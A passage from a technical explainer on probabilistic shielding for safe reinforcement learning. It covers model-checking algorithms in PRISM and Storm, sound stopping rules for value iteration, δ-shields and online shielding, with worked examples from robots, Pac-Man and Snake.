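with x_s fixed at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 in the winning region. The constraints keep x_s below the risk of every available action, and maximizing pushes it up to the smallest of them. In the example, x must satisfy x ≤ 0.05 + 0.95x, which means x ≤ 1, and also x ≤ 0.2, so the answer is 0.2. For V_max, one minimizes the sum and reverses the inequalities.

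Value iteration runs the recursion over h steps for h = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the values hardly change. It needs little memory because each round uses only the previous round's values. It can take exponential time, whereas linear programming takes polynomial time. Even so, most tools in competitions rely on value iteration, according to *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges et al., 2026). The paper's own tests support a refined version of value iteration as a sensible default, though no algorithm was the best on every model.

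A third option is policy iteration, which starts with any policy, computes its risk, and repeatedly switches to actions with lower risk until no such actions remain. Starting from "always wait", which has a risk of 1, it computes a risk of 0.2 for crossing, switches to crossing, and stops.

### What Storm and PRISM return

Most designers use an existing probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a model and a formal property and computes the probability that the model satisfies the property. PRISM and Storm are two of the main ones. Both accept models in the PRISM language, which describes a model with a short program instead of a list of states.

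In PRISM, the query `Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]` computes the minimal risk, where `F` again means "eventually" and "unsafe" is the designer's label for the unsafe states. *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, explains that such a query returns the minimum over all policies and that the tool can also generate a policy that achieves it. For a robot starting in A, the minimal risk is 0.2 and the policy is to cross. With `F<=4` in place of `F`, the result is 0.185.

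Storm can return a probability or a yes-or-no answer. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1. In a model with choices, "yes" means that the probability is below 0.1 under every policy, so the answer depends on V_max. The user can also ask whether some policy satisfies the limit, which depends on V_min. With a limit of 0.25, the answer for the robot in A is "no" for every policy and "yes" for some policy. The computer may also run out of memory or time before it finds an answer.

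A shield needs the minimal risk of every state it may encounter, not only the initial state. This takes no extra computation because the algorithms solve for all states together. The program that builds the shield can call Storm from Python, collect the values and compute each action's risk as a weighted sum of them.

### Stopping value iteration too early

Value iteration starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below. After h rounds it has counted only the violations that happen within h steps. If it stops after four rounds in the example, the computed risk of A is 0.185 instead of 0.2, and waiting becomes the recommended action. Underestimating risk is dangerous for a shield because it can let through actions that the safety threshold forbids.

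Value iteration usually stops once no value has changed by more than some small ε, such as one in a million, in the latest round. The values can still be far from the true probabilities at that point. For example, suppose a robot is driving down a very long corridor. Each second it collides with probability 0.0000001, reaches its dock with the same probability, and otherwise drives on. The two endings are equally likely, so the true risk of collision is one half. The first round raises the computed risk from 0 to 0.0000001. This change is smaller than ε, so the algorithm stops and returns a risk of one in ten million.

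Measuring the change relative to the current value helps, but not enough. With a relative limit of one in a million, value iteration would run for about 900,000 rounds in the corridor and return 0.083.

Forejt and colleagues warned in their tutorial that neither test guarantees an error below ε, and tools have returned wrong answers in practice. Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and Storm on a five-state MDP in which the maximal probability of reaching a target is 0.75. With ε = 10⁻⁶, both tools returned 0.7248. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the answer was 0.7497. The output did not show how large the error was in either case.

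Hartmanns and colleagues built a harder case from two chains of states, in which each move forward has a 50% chance of sending the agent back to the start. With chains of length 20, simple value iteration returned a minimal probability of 0.247 instead of the correct value of one third. If reaching the end of the chain were a violation and the threshold were 0.3, a designer would wrongly conclude that a safe policy exists.

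### Bounds from both sides

The remedy is to approximate the risk from above as well as from below. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade earlier, when two groups independently found one. Haddad and Monmege call their version interval iteration in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016).

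The algorithm runs the recursion twice, once starting with 0 in every state that is not unsafe, and once starting with 1 everywhere except in the winning region, where the risk stays at 0. The true value lies between the values from the two runs, so the algorithm can stop once they are less than 2ε apart and return the midpoint, which is off by less than ε. In state A, the lower values are 0, 0.05, 0.0975, 0.143, 0.185 and 0.2, and the upper values are 1 and then 0.2 from the first round on, so the two coincide after five rounds.

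The winning region has to be fixed at 0. If the bay started at 1 in the upper run, it would stay at 1, because its value depends only on itself. Crossing would then appear to have a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the upper value for A would never change.

After n rounds, the gap between the two runs is at most the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent's outcome is still undecided after n steps. In state A, the gap is therefore at most 0.95ⁿ. In the long corridor, the outcome almost always stays undecided for a long time, and the gap takes about 66 million rounds to fall below two in a million. Interval iteration would get the right answer, but slowly. On the example where PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248, both tools took roughly 300,000 rounds with interval iteration.

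Quatmann and Katoen's method uses the runs that have already ended to bound what the open runs can still contribute. It tracks the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still open. After one second in the corridor, the probability of a collision is 0.0000001 and the probability that the run has ended either way is 0.0000002, a ratio of one half. Because the corridor is the only state whose outcome is still open, the upper and lower bounds both equal one half after a single round. Ordinary models usually take more rounds, but on a large set of them the method was about 20 percent faster than interval iteration on average.

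Rounding remains a source of error. Computers usually store probabilities as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and Hensel and colleagues point out that even 1/10 cannot be stored exactly. Interval iteration handles this by rounding the lower values down and the upper values up. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) proved an implementation correct using a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The implementation ran about as well as the leading unverified tools.

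Linear programming is exact in theory, but rounding errors still affect solvers that use floating-point arithmetic. Every such solver that Hartmanns and colleagues tried on their chains failed once the chains were long enough. The widely used solver Gurobi failed beyond length 18 with its default settings. Storm's engine for exact fractions gave the correct result but took longer.

### Inductive upper bounds

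A designer may not need the exact risk, because an upper bound is enough for safety. There is a simple way to check that a number is an upper bound, however it was obtained.

Let β assign each state a number between 0 and 1. Applying one round of the recursion to β gives a new function Bβ, where (Bβ)(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) otherwise. The function β is inductive if this round does not increase its value in any state, that is, if (Bβ)(s) ≤ β(s) for every s. Every inductive function is an upper bound on the minimal risk.

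The proof constructs a policy whose risk stays within the bound. In an unsafe state s, (Bβ)(s) is 1, so β(s) must be 1 too. In every other state s, the condition means that some action a satisfies Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s). Let π be a policy that always takes such an action, and let r_h(s) be the probability that π reaches an unsafe state from s within h steps.

- For h = 0, this probability is 1 in unsafe states, where β is also 1, and 0 elsewhere. So r₀(s) ≤ β(s) everywhere.
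- Suppose r_h(s) ≤ β(s) everywhere. In a state s that is not unsafe, r_{h+1}(s) is the average of r_h(s′) over the outcomes of π's action. This is at most the average of β(s′), which is at most β(s) by the choice of the action. In an unsafe state both sides are 1.

By induction, r_h(s) ≤ β(s) for every h. As h grows, r_h(s) rises towards the probability that π ever reaches an unsafe state, so that probability is also at most β(s). V_min(s) is the lowest such probability over all policies, so V_min(s) ≤ β(s).

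In the example, β is 0 at the bay and 1 at the collision. If β(A) = 0.2, waiting yields 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.24 and crossing yields 0.2. The minimum, 0.2, does not exceed β(A), so the function is inductive. If β(A) = 0.3, waiting yields 0.335 and crossing still yields 0.2, so the function passes again, but the bound is looser. If β(A) = 0.185, the value after four rounds, waiting yields about 0.226 and crossing yields 0.2. Both exceed 0.185, so the function fails the check, which shows that four rounds were too few.

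An inductive function can stop being inductive when a single value is raised. If β(A) stays at 0.3 but the bay's value rises from 0 to 0.5, crossing yields 0.6 and waiting 0.335, both above 0.3, so the check fails. The check must therefore cover the whole function, but this takes only one pass over the model.

The same method does not work for lower bounds. A function that is 1 everywhere never decreases under the recursion, but 1 is not a lower bound on the risk in state A, which is 0.2. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require extra evidence for a lower bound on V_min: a step count for each state, which shows that the agent cannot be certain of avoiding the target. A safety guarantee depends only on the upper bound.

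Chatterjee and colleagues use such functions as certificates. Storm computes the risks together with a certificate, and a separate, much simpler program checks the certificate using exact fractions. They proved the mathematics behind the check in a proof assistant, so users no longer have to trust Storm's large code base. The checks also uncovered errors in the team's own additions to Storm during development.

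Several methods can find an inductive function. In exact arithmetic, the upper values of interval iteration form one in every round. Optimistic value iteration runs from below, raises the result slightly and tests whether the raised function is inductive. In the example, 0.186 fails the test after four rounds and 0.201 passes after five. *PrIC3* (2020) builds a sequence of functions, each of which bounds the maximal risk over one more step than the previous one. If two neighbouring functions coincide, that function is inductive and bounds the risk over an unlimited horizon.

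Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield on an inductive function and require its value at the start to be at most the safety threshold. If the function is loose, the guarantee still holds, but the shield restricts the agent more than necessary. With a threshold of 0.25 and β(A) = 0.3, they could not construct the shield, even though crossing immediately would meet the threshold.

### How the cost grows

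Each round of value iteration goes through every transition of the model once, but the number of rounds varies widely between models. Forejt and colleagues timed the method on standard examples. A wireless network protocol with 1.6 million states took 825 rounds and 2.3 seconds. A protocol in which processes toss coins to reach agreement had only 166,000 states but took more than 70,000 rounds and about six minutes.

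*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives a complexity that is polynomial in the size of the model, but the number of states grows quickly with each added vehicle or variable. A third transporter would raise the factory's 375,000 states to 25 million, and a fourth to about 1.6 billion. Every additional yes-or-no variable, such as whether a door is open, doubles the number. The rule's automaton also adds states, but rules in shielding are usually short, so the number of vehicles and variables matters more.

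Storm can shrink a model by storing its states in a compressed graph instead of a list, and by merging states that behave identically. If two transporters follow the same rules, swapping their positions doesn't affect safety, and merging each pair of swapped states removes almost half of the states. These methods depend on regularities that the model of a factory with many different vehicles may lack.

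A limited horizon also saves work, since only a small part of the 1.6 billion states can occur in the next few steps. Könighofer and colleagues use this to handle environments too large to analyse in advance. They compute the risks for the robot's next decision while the robot is still on its way to the point where it must decide.

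## Blocking actions that are much riskier than the safest one

After computing the risk of every action, a designer still needs a rule for deciding which risks are too high. The δ-shield, which Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2018, blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the risk of the safest action in the same state. This rule always leaves the agent at least one move, and it prevented many collisions in simulations. However, it does not keep the total probability of a violation below a chosen threshold.

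### The rule

The designer chooses a number δ between 0 and 1, which has nothing to do with the transition function δ of a safety automaton. In state s, the shield allows action a if

δ · (risk of a) ≤ V_min(s)

As before, the risk of an action a is calculated assuming the safest possible choices after a. The shield allows actions up to 1/δ times as risky as the safest one.

Suppose that at a junction, going north has a risk of 0.02, going west 0.03 and going east 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the limit is twice the minimal risk, or 0.04, so the shield allows north and west and blocks east. With δ = 0.8, the limit falls to 0.025 and the shield allows only north. With δ = 0.2, the limit rises to 0.1 and the shield allows all three. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The risks do not depend on δ, so the shield can store them in a table and use a different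 δ during a run without new model checking.

### From observed traffic to a table of risks

Jansen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by counting routes in small layouts, with a separate count for each zone the robot can be in, such as "near" or "far". The zones reduce the data needed and let the designer transfer the estimates to a larger layout, but this assumes that the transporter behaves the same way wherever the robot is within a zone. If the transporter brakes only when the robot is two metres away, the estimate for "near" mixes two kinds of behaviour.

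The designer then builds an MDP from the estimates and the map of the new layout, containing only positions and turns. The robot's own move always succeeds, and then each transporter moves at random on its turn. The risk of a move is therefore the minimal risk of the state it leads to.

Rewards stay out of this model to keep it small, and the agent learns about them in the full environment.

### Why a move always remains

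The shield always allows the safest action in a state, because that action's risk is exactly V_min(s), and multiplying it by a δ of at most 1 cannot make it larger.

Jansen and colleagues also show that the shield does not change the minimal risk of any state, because the safest actions remain available everywhere. The risks computed without the shield therefore remain correct once it is in place, and the choice of which actions to block in one state does not depend on what the shield blocks in others.

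A fixed cut-off, such as a risk of at most 0.05 per action, has neither property. Suppose driving north leads a robot into a dead end with probability 0.1 and to safety otherwise. In the dead end, the safest of all moves, including standing still, has a risk of 0.4. Driving north then has a risk of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the cut-off permits it. But if the robot ends up in the dead end, the cut-off blocks every move. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 would still permit every move there with a risk of up to 0.8.

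Jansen and colleagues also consider a stricter cut-off, which assumes the agent makes the worst possible choices after the action instead of the safest ones. An action that passes keeps the risk below the cut-off whatever the agent does next. They decided against this stricter cut-off because it, too, can leave the agent with no allowed action, and because it may restrict the agent too much.

Designers who prefer a fixed cut-off need a fallback for states where no action meets it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative rule instead. Its shield allows every action with a risk of at most θ and, if there is none, every action whose risk is within κ of the lowest.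 Suppose θ = 0.1 and κ = 0.02. If the actions in a state have risks of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.3, the first two meet the cut-off and are allowed. If the risks are 0.15, 0.16 and 0.4, none meets the cut-off, and the fallback allows the first two. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of fallback.

### Making the computation feasible

Even without rewards, the models were too large to analyse in one piece. Jansen and colleagues reduced the work in several ways.

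They computed risk over a limited number of steps, ten in their experiments. In their examples, a collision was often certain over an unlimited horizon. Every action then has a risk of 1, so a δ-shield blocks nothing. A short horizon also limits how far errors in the estimated probabilities can accumulate. However, the computed risks don't account for collisions after the tenth step.

They also computed the shield separately for each decision state, which is possible because the decisions do not depend on each other. Each calculation needs only the states reachable within the horizon, and several processors can share the work. If only a few places are critical, such as the crossings near a warehouse exit, the designer can compute the shield for those alone.

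The largest saving came from treating the other vehicles separately. The factory model with two transporters had 375,000 states. With the same 50 positions per vehicle, a model with one transporter has 50² × 2 = 5,000, so two such models have only 10,000 between them. If the minimal risk of meeting the first transporter is r₁ and that of meeting the second is r₂, the combined risk is

r₁ + r₂ − r₁ · r₂

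which is the usual formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Risks of 0.1 and 0.2 combine to 0.28. A vehicle too far away to reach the robot within the horizon drops out altogether.

### When two transporters require opposite moves

Jansen and colleagues justify the formula by arguing that a crash with one vehicle is statistically independent of a crash with another. This can hold for a robot that follows a fixed route while the transporters move independently. But r₁ and r₂ are minimal risks, and the robot may have to take a different route to achieve each one.

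Suppose "east" leads into an aisle with two exits, north and south, and the robot must leave by one of them at its next move. One transporter blocks the north exit with probability 0.5, another blocks the south exit with probability 0.5, and the robot cannot see either before it chooses. A model with only the first transporter gives a minimal risk of 0, because the robot can leave by the south exit. A model with only the second also gives 0, because the north exit is free. The formula combines these to 0, but the true minimal risk is 0.5, because the robot can leave by only one exit.

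The relative rule makes this error worse. Suppose the robot could also stay in the main aisle, with a risk of 0.01. The shield assigns "east" a risk of 0 and treats it as the safest action. Since δ · 0.01 is greater than 0 for every positive δ, the shield blocks the main aisle. The robot then has to move east, where the true risk is 0.5. A joint model of all transporters within reach would avoid the error, but it would bring back the large state space.

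### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, a game of collecting dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. The learner, a simple Q-learning agent, estimated each action's long-term reward from only three features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. It received 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost caught it. For the classic maze, the safety-relevant model had about 10¹² states, compared with about 10⁵⁰ for the full game. Storm analysed this smaller model as many separate models of roughly a million states each.

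The scores and win rates are for 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Average score without / with shield | Games won without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 / 535 | 4% / 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 / 254 | 4% / 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 / −41 | 1% / 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 / 340 | 0% / 0% |

The shield helped most in the smallest maze. In the largest, the learner won no games with or without the shield, although the shielded learner collected far more dots before a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to stop them from surrounding the player. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, since a player can often escape each ghost on its own but not all at once. The experiment did not separate the two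 causes.

The second test was a warehouse in which forklifts carry packages from the shelves to a single exit. Some corridors are too narrow for two forklifts to pass, and the area near the exit is crowded. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, varied the number of crossings near the exit at which the shield was active:

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Runs completed |
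|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. Each run ended either with all packages delivered or with a collision. Even with eight shielded crossings, 29 percent ended in a collision.

These results are good evidence that shields help learning, at least compared with a simple unshielded learner. They did not test a guarantee, because there was no threshold for the total risk. Jansen and colleagues also lowered δ whenever the learner stopped making progress and restored it when progress resumed, so the win rates do not correspond to any single level of strictness.

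### How small risks add up

An action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but a δ-shield doesn't force it to do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation very likely.

Heck and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain of three states. In terms of the factory, a robot has to pass two crossings and then a gate. At each crossing it can wait for a gap, which is safe, or hurry, which causes a collision with probability 0.1. At the gate it collides with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The safety threshold is 0.2.

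| First crossing | Second crossing | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.1 | Yes |
| Hurry | Wait | 0.19 | Yes |
| Wait | Hurry | 0.19 | Yes |
| Hurry | Hurry | 0.271 | No |

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the robot to hurry at the first crossing. The minimal risk there is 0.1, and hurrying has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, half of which is 0.095, below the minimal risk. If the robot gets through, the risks are the same at the second crossing, so the shield allows it to hurry again. Each decision passes the shield's test, but a tenth of all runs have already ended in a collision by the second crossing, and the total collision risk is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271.

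No other value of δ solves the problem. If δ is at most about 0.526, the shield allows hurrying at both crossings, which is unsafe. Above that, it allows hurrying at neither, which also rules out the two safe policies that hurry once. A fixed cut-off for each action has the same problem. A cut-off equal to the threshold of 0.2 allows hurrying at both crossings, and any cut-off below 0.19 allows it at neither. To allow exactly one hurry, the shield would have to remember what happened at the first crossing, as shields with a risk budget do.

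*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example for a fixed cut-off. At each of four steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 0.1 chance of a violation, and the total probability of a violation must stay within 0.1. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still meet this limit from its current state allows the risky action every time. An agent that always takes it commits a violation with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The article accepts this weakness because shields that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They can even block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. Forbidding risky actions altogether would work in this example, but in other models it could leave the agent with no move.

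The total risk can grow quickly because each allowed action can raise the minimal risk, averaged over its outcomes, by a factor of at most 1/δ. The probability of a violation within T decisions is therefore at most V_min(s₀)/δᵀ. With δ = 0.5 and an initial minimal risk of 0.1, this bound is 0.4 after two decisions. After four, it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability.

In some models the total reaches 1. The robot at the edge of the busy lane had a risk of 0.24 if it waited once more and 0.2 if it crossed. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows it to wait. Since the risks are the same at the next step, the shield allows the robot to wait forever, and a robot that does so is certain to be hit eventually.

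Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which taking just one action that the δ-shield allows makes the threshold impossible for any policy to meet. For example, with a threshold of 0.2 and δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3, the shield allows the riskier action even though its risk is above the threshold.

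### Choosing δ

Heck and colleagues call δ hard to tune, partly because the same value has very different effects in different states. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001, δ = 0.5 blocks every action with a risk above 0.002. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5, the same δ blocks nothing, not even an action that is certain to cause a collision. The shield therefore allows the most risk where the agent is already in danger. Jansen and colleagues allow δ to vary from state to state, and the designer can raise it to 1 in critical situations. The designer then has to choose many values instead of one.

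If the safest action has no risk, a δ-shield with any positive δ blocks every action that has some. If the robot had a risk-free alternative, the shield would keep it out of the passage with the bombs, just as an absolute shield does. In all of Heck and colleagues' test models, the minimal risk at the start was zero and the δ-shield behaved exactly like an absolute shield. It could therefore block actions even when every policy's risk was within the threshold.

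The ratio also depends heavily on small estimates, which are the hardest to get right. Suppose a transporter enters a corridor 2 percent of the time. The chance of never seeing it enter in 40 observations is 45 percent. The model would then give the corridor a risk of zero, and the shield would block every alternative with a positive risk.

A shield can avoid the problem at zero by comparing probabilities of staying safe instead of risks. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) allows an action if its probability of staying safe is at least λ times the highest achievable. With λ = 0.95 and a perfectly safe alternative, this permits risks of up to 5 percent. The same number permits different risks when used as λ than when used as δ. If the safest action has a risk of 10 percent, δ = 0.5 permits risks of up to 20 percent, while λ = 0.5 permits up to 55 percent, because an action then needs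 only half of the safest action's 90 percent probability of staying safe.

Another option is an additive rule, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the minimal risk by at most a fixed amount κ. This rule also allows slightly risky actions when a perfectly safe one is available, and it always leaves the agent at least one action. Hurrying adds 0.09 to the minimal risk at each of the two crossings, so the rule allows hurrying at both or at neither. After T decisions, the probability that a violation has occurred is at most V_min(s₀) + T · κ. To keep this bound within a threshold of 0.2 over 20 decisions, starting from a minimal risk of 0.1, the designer would have to set κ to at most 0.005, which forbids hurrying at both crossings.

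In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the additive shield often behaved either like an absolute shield or like no shield at all. In a power-management problem, where a device serves requests until its battery runs out, the shield let every action through at all three thresholds tested. Even at a threshold of 0.01, an agent that optimized only for reward broke the safety rule with probability 0.479. In a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, the shield let through only 2 percent of such an agent's actions at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, no more than the absolute shield did.

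## Building the shield at run time from the states reachable soon

A shield computed in advance needs the risk of every action in every state, including states that the agent will never enter. Computing these risks took 5.5 hours for the largest Pac-Man maze. In 2020 Könighofer and colleagues proposed computing the risks while the agent is running, and only for its next decision. Many agents have idle time between decisions. A robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to choose until it reaches the far end, and a computer can use those seconds to work out which of the next corridors will be too dangerous. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) is a longer version that adds experiments with stronger learners.

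### Positions, task queues and turns

The method describes the factory as a graph. Each node is a place where a vehicle can be, and each edge is a single step from one place to another. A task is a sequence of connected edges, such as the steps from one end of a corridor to the other. The robot can pick a new task only at certain nodes, called decision locations. Every task must end at a decision location, and every decision location must offer at least one task, so the robot can always start another task when it finishes one.

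The transporters also carry out tasks, but they choose them at random. For each decision location, the designer supplies the probability that a transporter there will choose each available task. In the basic model, these probabilities depend only on the location. Könighofer and colleagues expect that more complicated behavior, such as choices that depend on where a transporter has been, would be harder to model but would hardly change the computing time.

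A state has three parts:

- the position of every vehicle,
- the task queue of every vehicle, which holds the remaining steps of its current task,
- whose turn it is.

Positions alone would not be enough. A transporter halfway down a corridor might be driving in either direction, and its queue shows which.

The vehicles take turns, starting with the robot. On its turn, a vehicle picks a task if its queue is empty, then carries out the first step in its queue. When the robot has to pick a task, the state is a decision state, and the MDP has one action for each available task. Transporters pick their tasks at random, which is the only randomness in the model. In all other states, the queue determines what happens next. The complete MDP would be enormous, and the program never builds it.

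### A model of the near future

When the robot picks a task of k steps, the program explores forwards from the current state in rounds, with every vehicle taking one turn per round. During the first k rounds, the robot only carries out its task, while the transporters may finish theirs and pick new ones. The states reached after k rounds are the arrival states, which Könighofer and colleagues call first decision states. The robot is at the same junction in all of them, but the transporters may be anywhere they can reach in k rounds. The program then explores h more rounds from the arrival states, and during these rounds the robot may pick any task it is offered.

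Every state in this small MDP also contains a counter d of completed rounds. Picking a task leaves d unchanged, and d rises by one when the last vehicle in the round has moved. The exploration stops at d = k + h.

Because of the counter d, the small MDP has no cycles, so a run never returns to a state it has left. Every move either passes the turn to the next vehicle in the round or ends the round and raises d. Picking a task fills an empty queue, so a vehicle cannot do it twice in the same turn. A transporter may drive to a crossing and back to where it started, but d is higher by then, so the state is different.

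Because the model has no cycles, the program can compute all the risks in one backward pass, whereas value iteration on a model with cycles has to repeat such passes. The program applies the recursion for minimal risk, starting with the states at d = k + h and handling each state after all of its successors. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the running time is proportional to the number of transitions. The drawback of the acyclic model is that the same arrangement of vehicles can appear several times, once for each round in which it can occur.

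The program now has to give each task u that the junction offers a single value. To do so, it assumes that the robot takes u in every arrival state, and computes the minimal risk from the present moment:

val(u) = c + Σ Pr(s) · r(s, u), where the sum runs over all arrival states s

Pr(s) is the probability that the robot reaches s without a violation. The risk r(s, u) is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h rounds if the robot takes u in s. The constant c, the probability of a violation before the robot reaches the junction, is the same for every u because the robot has already committed to the corridor. The shield applies the δ rule to these values, so the task with the lowest value always remains available. The 2022 version also allows a fixed limit λ on the value and falls back to the safest task if no task meets the limit.

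### A corridor worked by hand

A robot enters a one-way corridor that leads to a junction in two steps. From the junction, an east corridor and a north corridor, each with three cells between its ends, lead to the same crossing. One transporter stands at that crossing with an empty queue. It takes the east corridor towards the junction with probability 0.1, the north corridor with probability 0.15, and otherwise the road to the docks, which are ten steps away. The robot and the transporter must never be in the same cell. The horizon is five rounds, one more than the robot needs to get from the junction to the crossing.

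In the first round the robot takes a step, then the transporter picks its task and takes a step. In the second round both take another step, and the robot reaches the junction. There are three arrival states, one for each task the transporter could have picked.

Suppose the transporter picked the east corridor and is now in the middle cell. If the robot also goes east, it enters the cell nearest the junction, and the transporter drives into it in the same round. If the robot goes north, it is out of the transporter's way and can stay ahead of it until the horizon ends. The same reasoning applies, with east and north swapped, if the transporter picked the north corridor. A transporter on its way to the docks cannot return in time to endanger the robot.

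| Transporter's choice | Probability | Risk of "east" on arrival | Risk of "north" on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| East corridor | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| North corridor | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Docks | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the task | | 0.1 | 0.15 |

No collision can happen before the robot arrives, so c is 0 and the values are weighted averages. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any task with a value of up to 0.2, which includes both corridors. But in one run out of ten, the transporter is in the east corridor when the robot arrives, and "east" then always leads to a collision. An agent that drove towards the transporter whenever it could would collide in a quarter of all runs.

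A stricter shield does not solve this, because it still applies a single list of allowed tasks to every arrival state. With δ = 1, the shield allows only "east", which has the lower average risk. The robot must then go east even if the transporter is plainly coming towards it. It collides in one run out of ten, although each of the three situations has at least one corridor with no risk.

One remedy is to keep the rows of the table separate and use the row for the state in which the robot arrives. The backward pass already computes these numbers. In the example, a shield with any positive δ would then block only the corridor with the transporter. Könighofer and colleagues describe roughly this approach at the start of both papers, as an analysis of each state the robot might reach, but their formal definition of the shield uses the average.

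### Recomputing after an observed move

Könighofer and colleagues reduce the problem by updating the forecast on the way. Whenever a transporter picks a new task and enough time remains before the robot's next decision, the program recomputes the values from the observed state. In the example, the transporter chooses in the first round, when the robot still has one step to go. The queues then determine all movements up to the junction, so only one arrival state is possible. If the transporter chose the east corridor, the new values are 1 for "east" and 0 for "north", and the shield blocks "east". If it chose the docks, both values are 0 and the robot may go either way.

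An update takes little computation because the transition probabilities have not changed and the first pass has already evaluated the states that can follow. The program can reuse those results and look up the values for a different starting state. A task with a value of 0 needs no update, because it was safe under every choice of the transporters.

Updating also removes an effect of the constant c, which can make the shield allow a much riskier action. Suppose the way to the junction carries a collision risk of c = 0.2, and going east from there adds 0.1 while going north adds 0.01, so the values are 0.3 and 0.21. With δ = 0.5 the shield allows "east", because half of 0.3 is less than 0.21, even though going east adds ten times as much risk as going north. Once the transporters' choices make it clear that the robot will reach the junction safely, c drops to 0 and the same δ blocks "east".

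An average can still mislead the shield if a transporter picks its task just before the robot arrives, since there may be no time for another update. But an average is the right measure of the robot's risk from choices the transporters make after it decides, because the robot cannot know those choices in advance.

### If the result comes too late

The computation has no upper time limit, so the robot may reach the junction before the shield is ready. In their survey of runtime enforcement, Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for agents that do not have to decide at every step and can stop without causing harm. A factory robot can wait a few seconds at the end of a corridor, but a car in moving traffic often cannot stop safely. The 2022 paper adds that the average time between decisions should be longer than the average computation time.

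Waiting also makes the forecast less accurate. The small MDP assumes that the robot picks a task and moves on as soon as it arrives. If the robot waits instead, the transporters keep moving and the values become outdated.

The method suits environments with long stretches between decisions for another reason. If every state is a decision state, the program has almost no time to compute, and the small MDP becomes very large because the robot's options multiply at every step.

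An earlier approach, model predictive shielding, also checks safety at run time. Before each action, it tests whether a fixed backup policy could still bring the system to a safe state within a few steps, and if not, it hands control to that policy. Könighofer and colleagues see their shield as different because it does its computation before the agent has to decide, which avoids a delay at the junction, and because it lets the agent choose any task that passes the check instead of imposing one.

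### Two-player Snake

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent eats theirs. A snake that runs into its own body or the other's loses. The crossings are the decision locations. The state has to include the snakes' bodies, so the program stores each snake's head, its tail and the crossings its body covers, and can infer the corridors in between. Every time the learner's snake entered a corridor, the program built a small MDP for the next crossing and passed it to Storm.

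They timed 200 such computations for each horizon from 10 to 29 on a laptop processor. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation finished in less than a second. At 20, the average was below one second, but the slowest took about three. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and close to 30 it averaged more than ten seconds, with the slowest computations taking minutes. Snakes of length 15 took only slightly longer than snakes of length 10.

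The exponential growth comes from the number of turns the snakes can take. If a snake of length l can make n decisions within the horizon, Könighofer and colleagues bound the number of its reachable states by h · lⁿ, and each opponent multiplies the total by a similar factor. The bound is loose, since with three decisions per snake, going from length 10 to length 15 would raise it elevenfold, and the measured times grew by less. A factory model should also grow more slowly than Snake. The position of a snake's body depends on its recent turns, so two routes to the same cell lead to different states, whereas two transporter routes lead to a single state if they end in the same round at the same place with the same queue.

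The learning experiment used a horizon of 15 and a simple Q-learning agent. The shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still in place, while the agent trained without a shield won 54.

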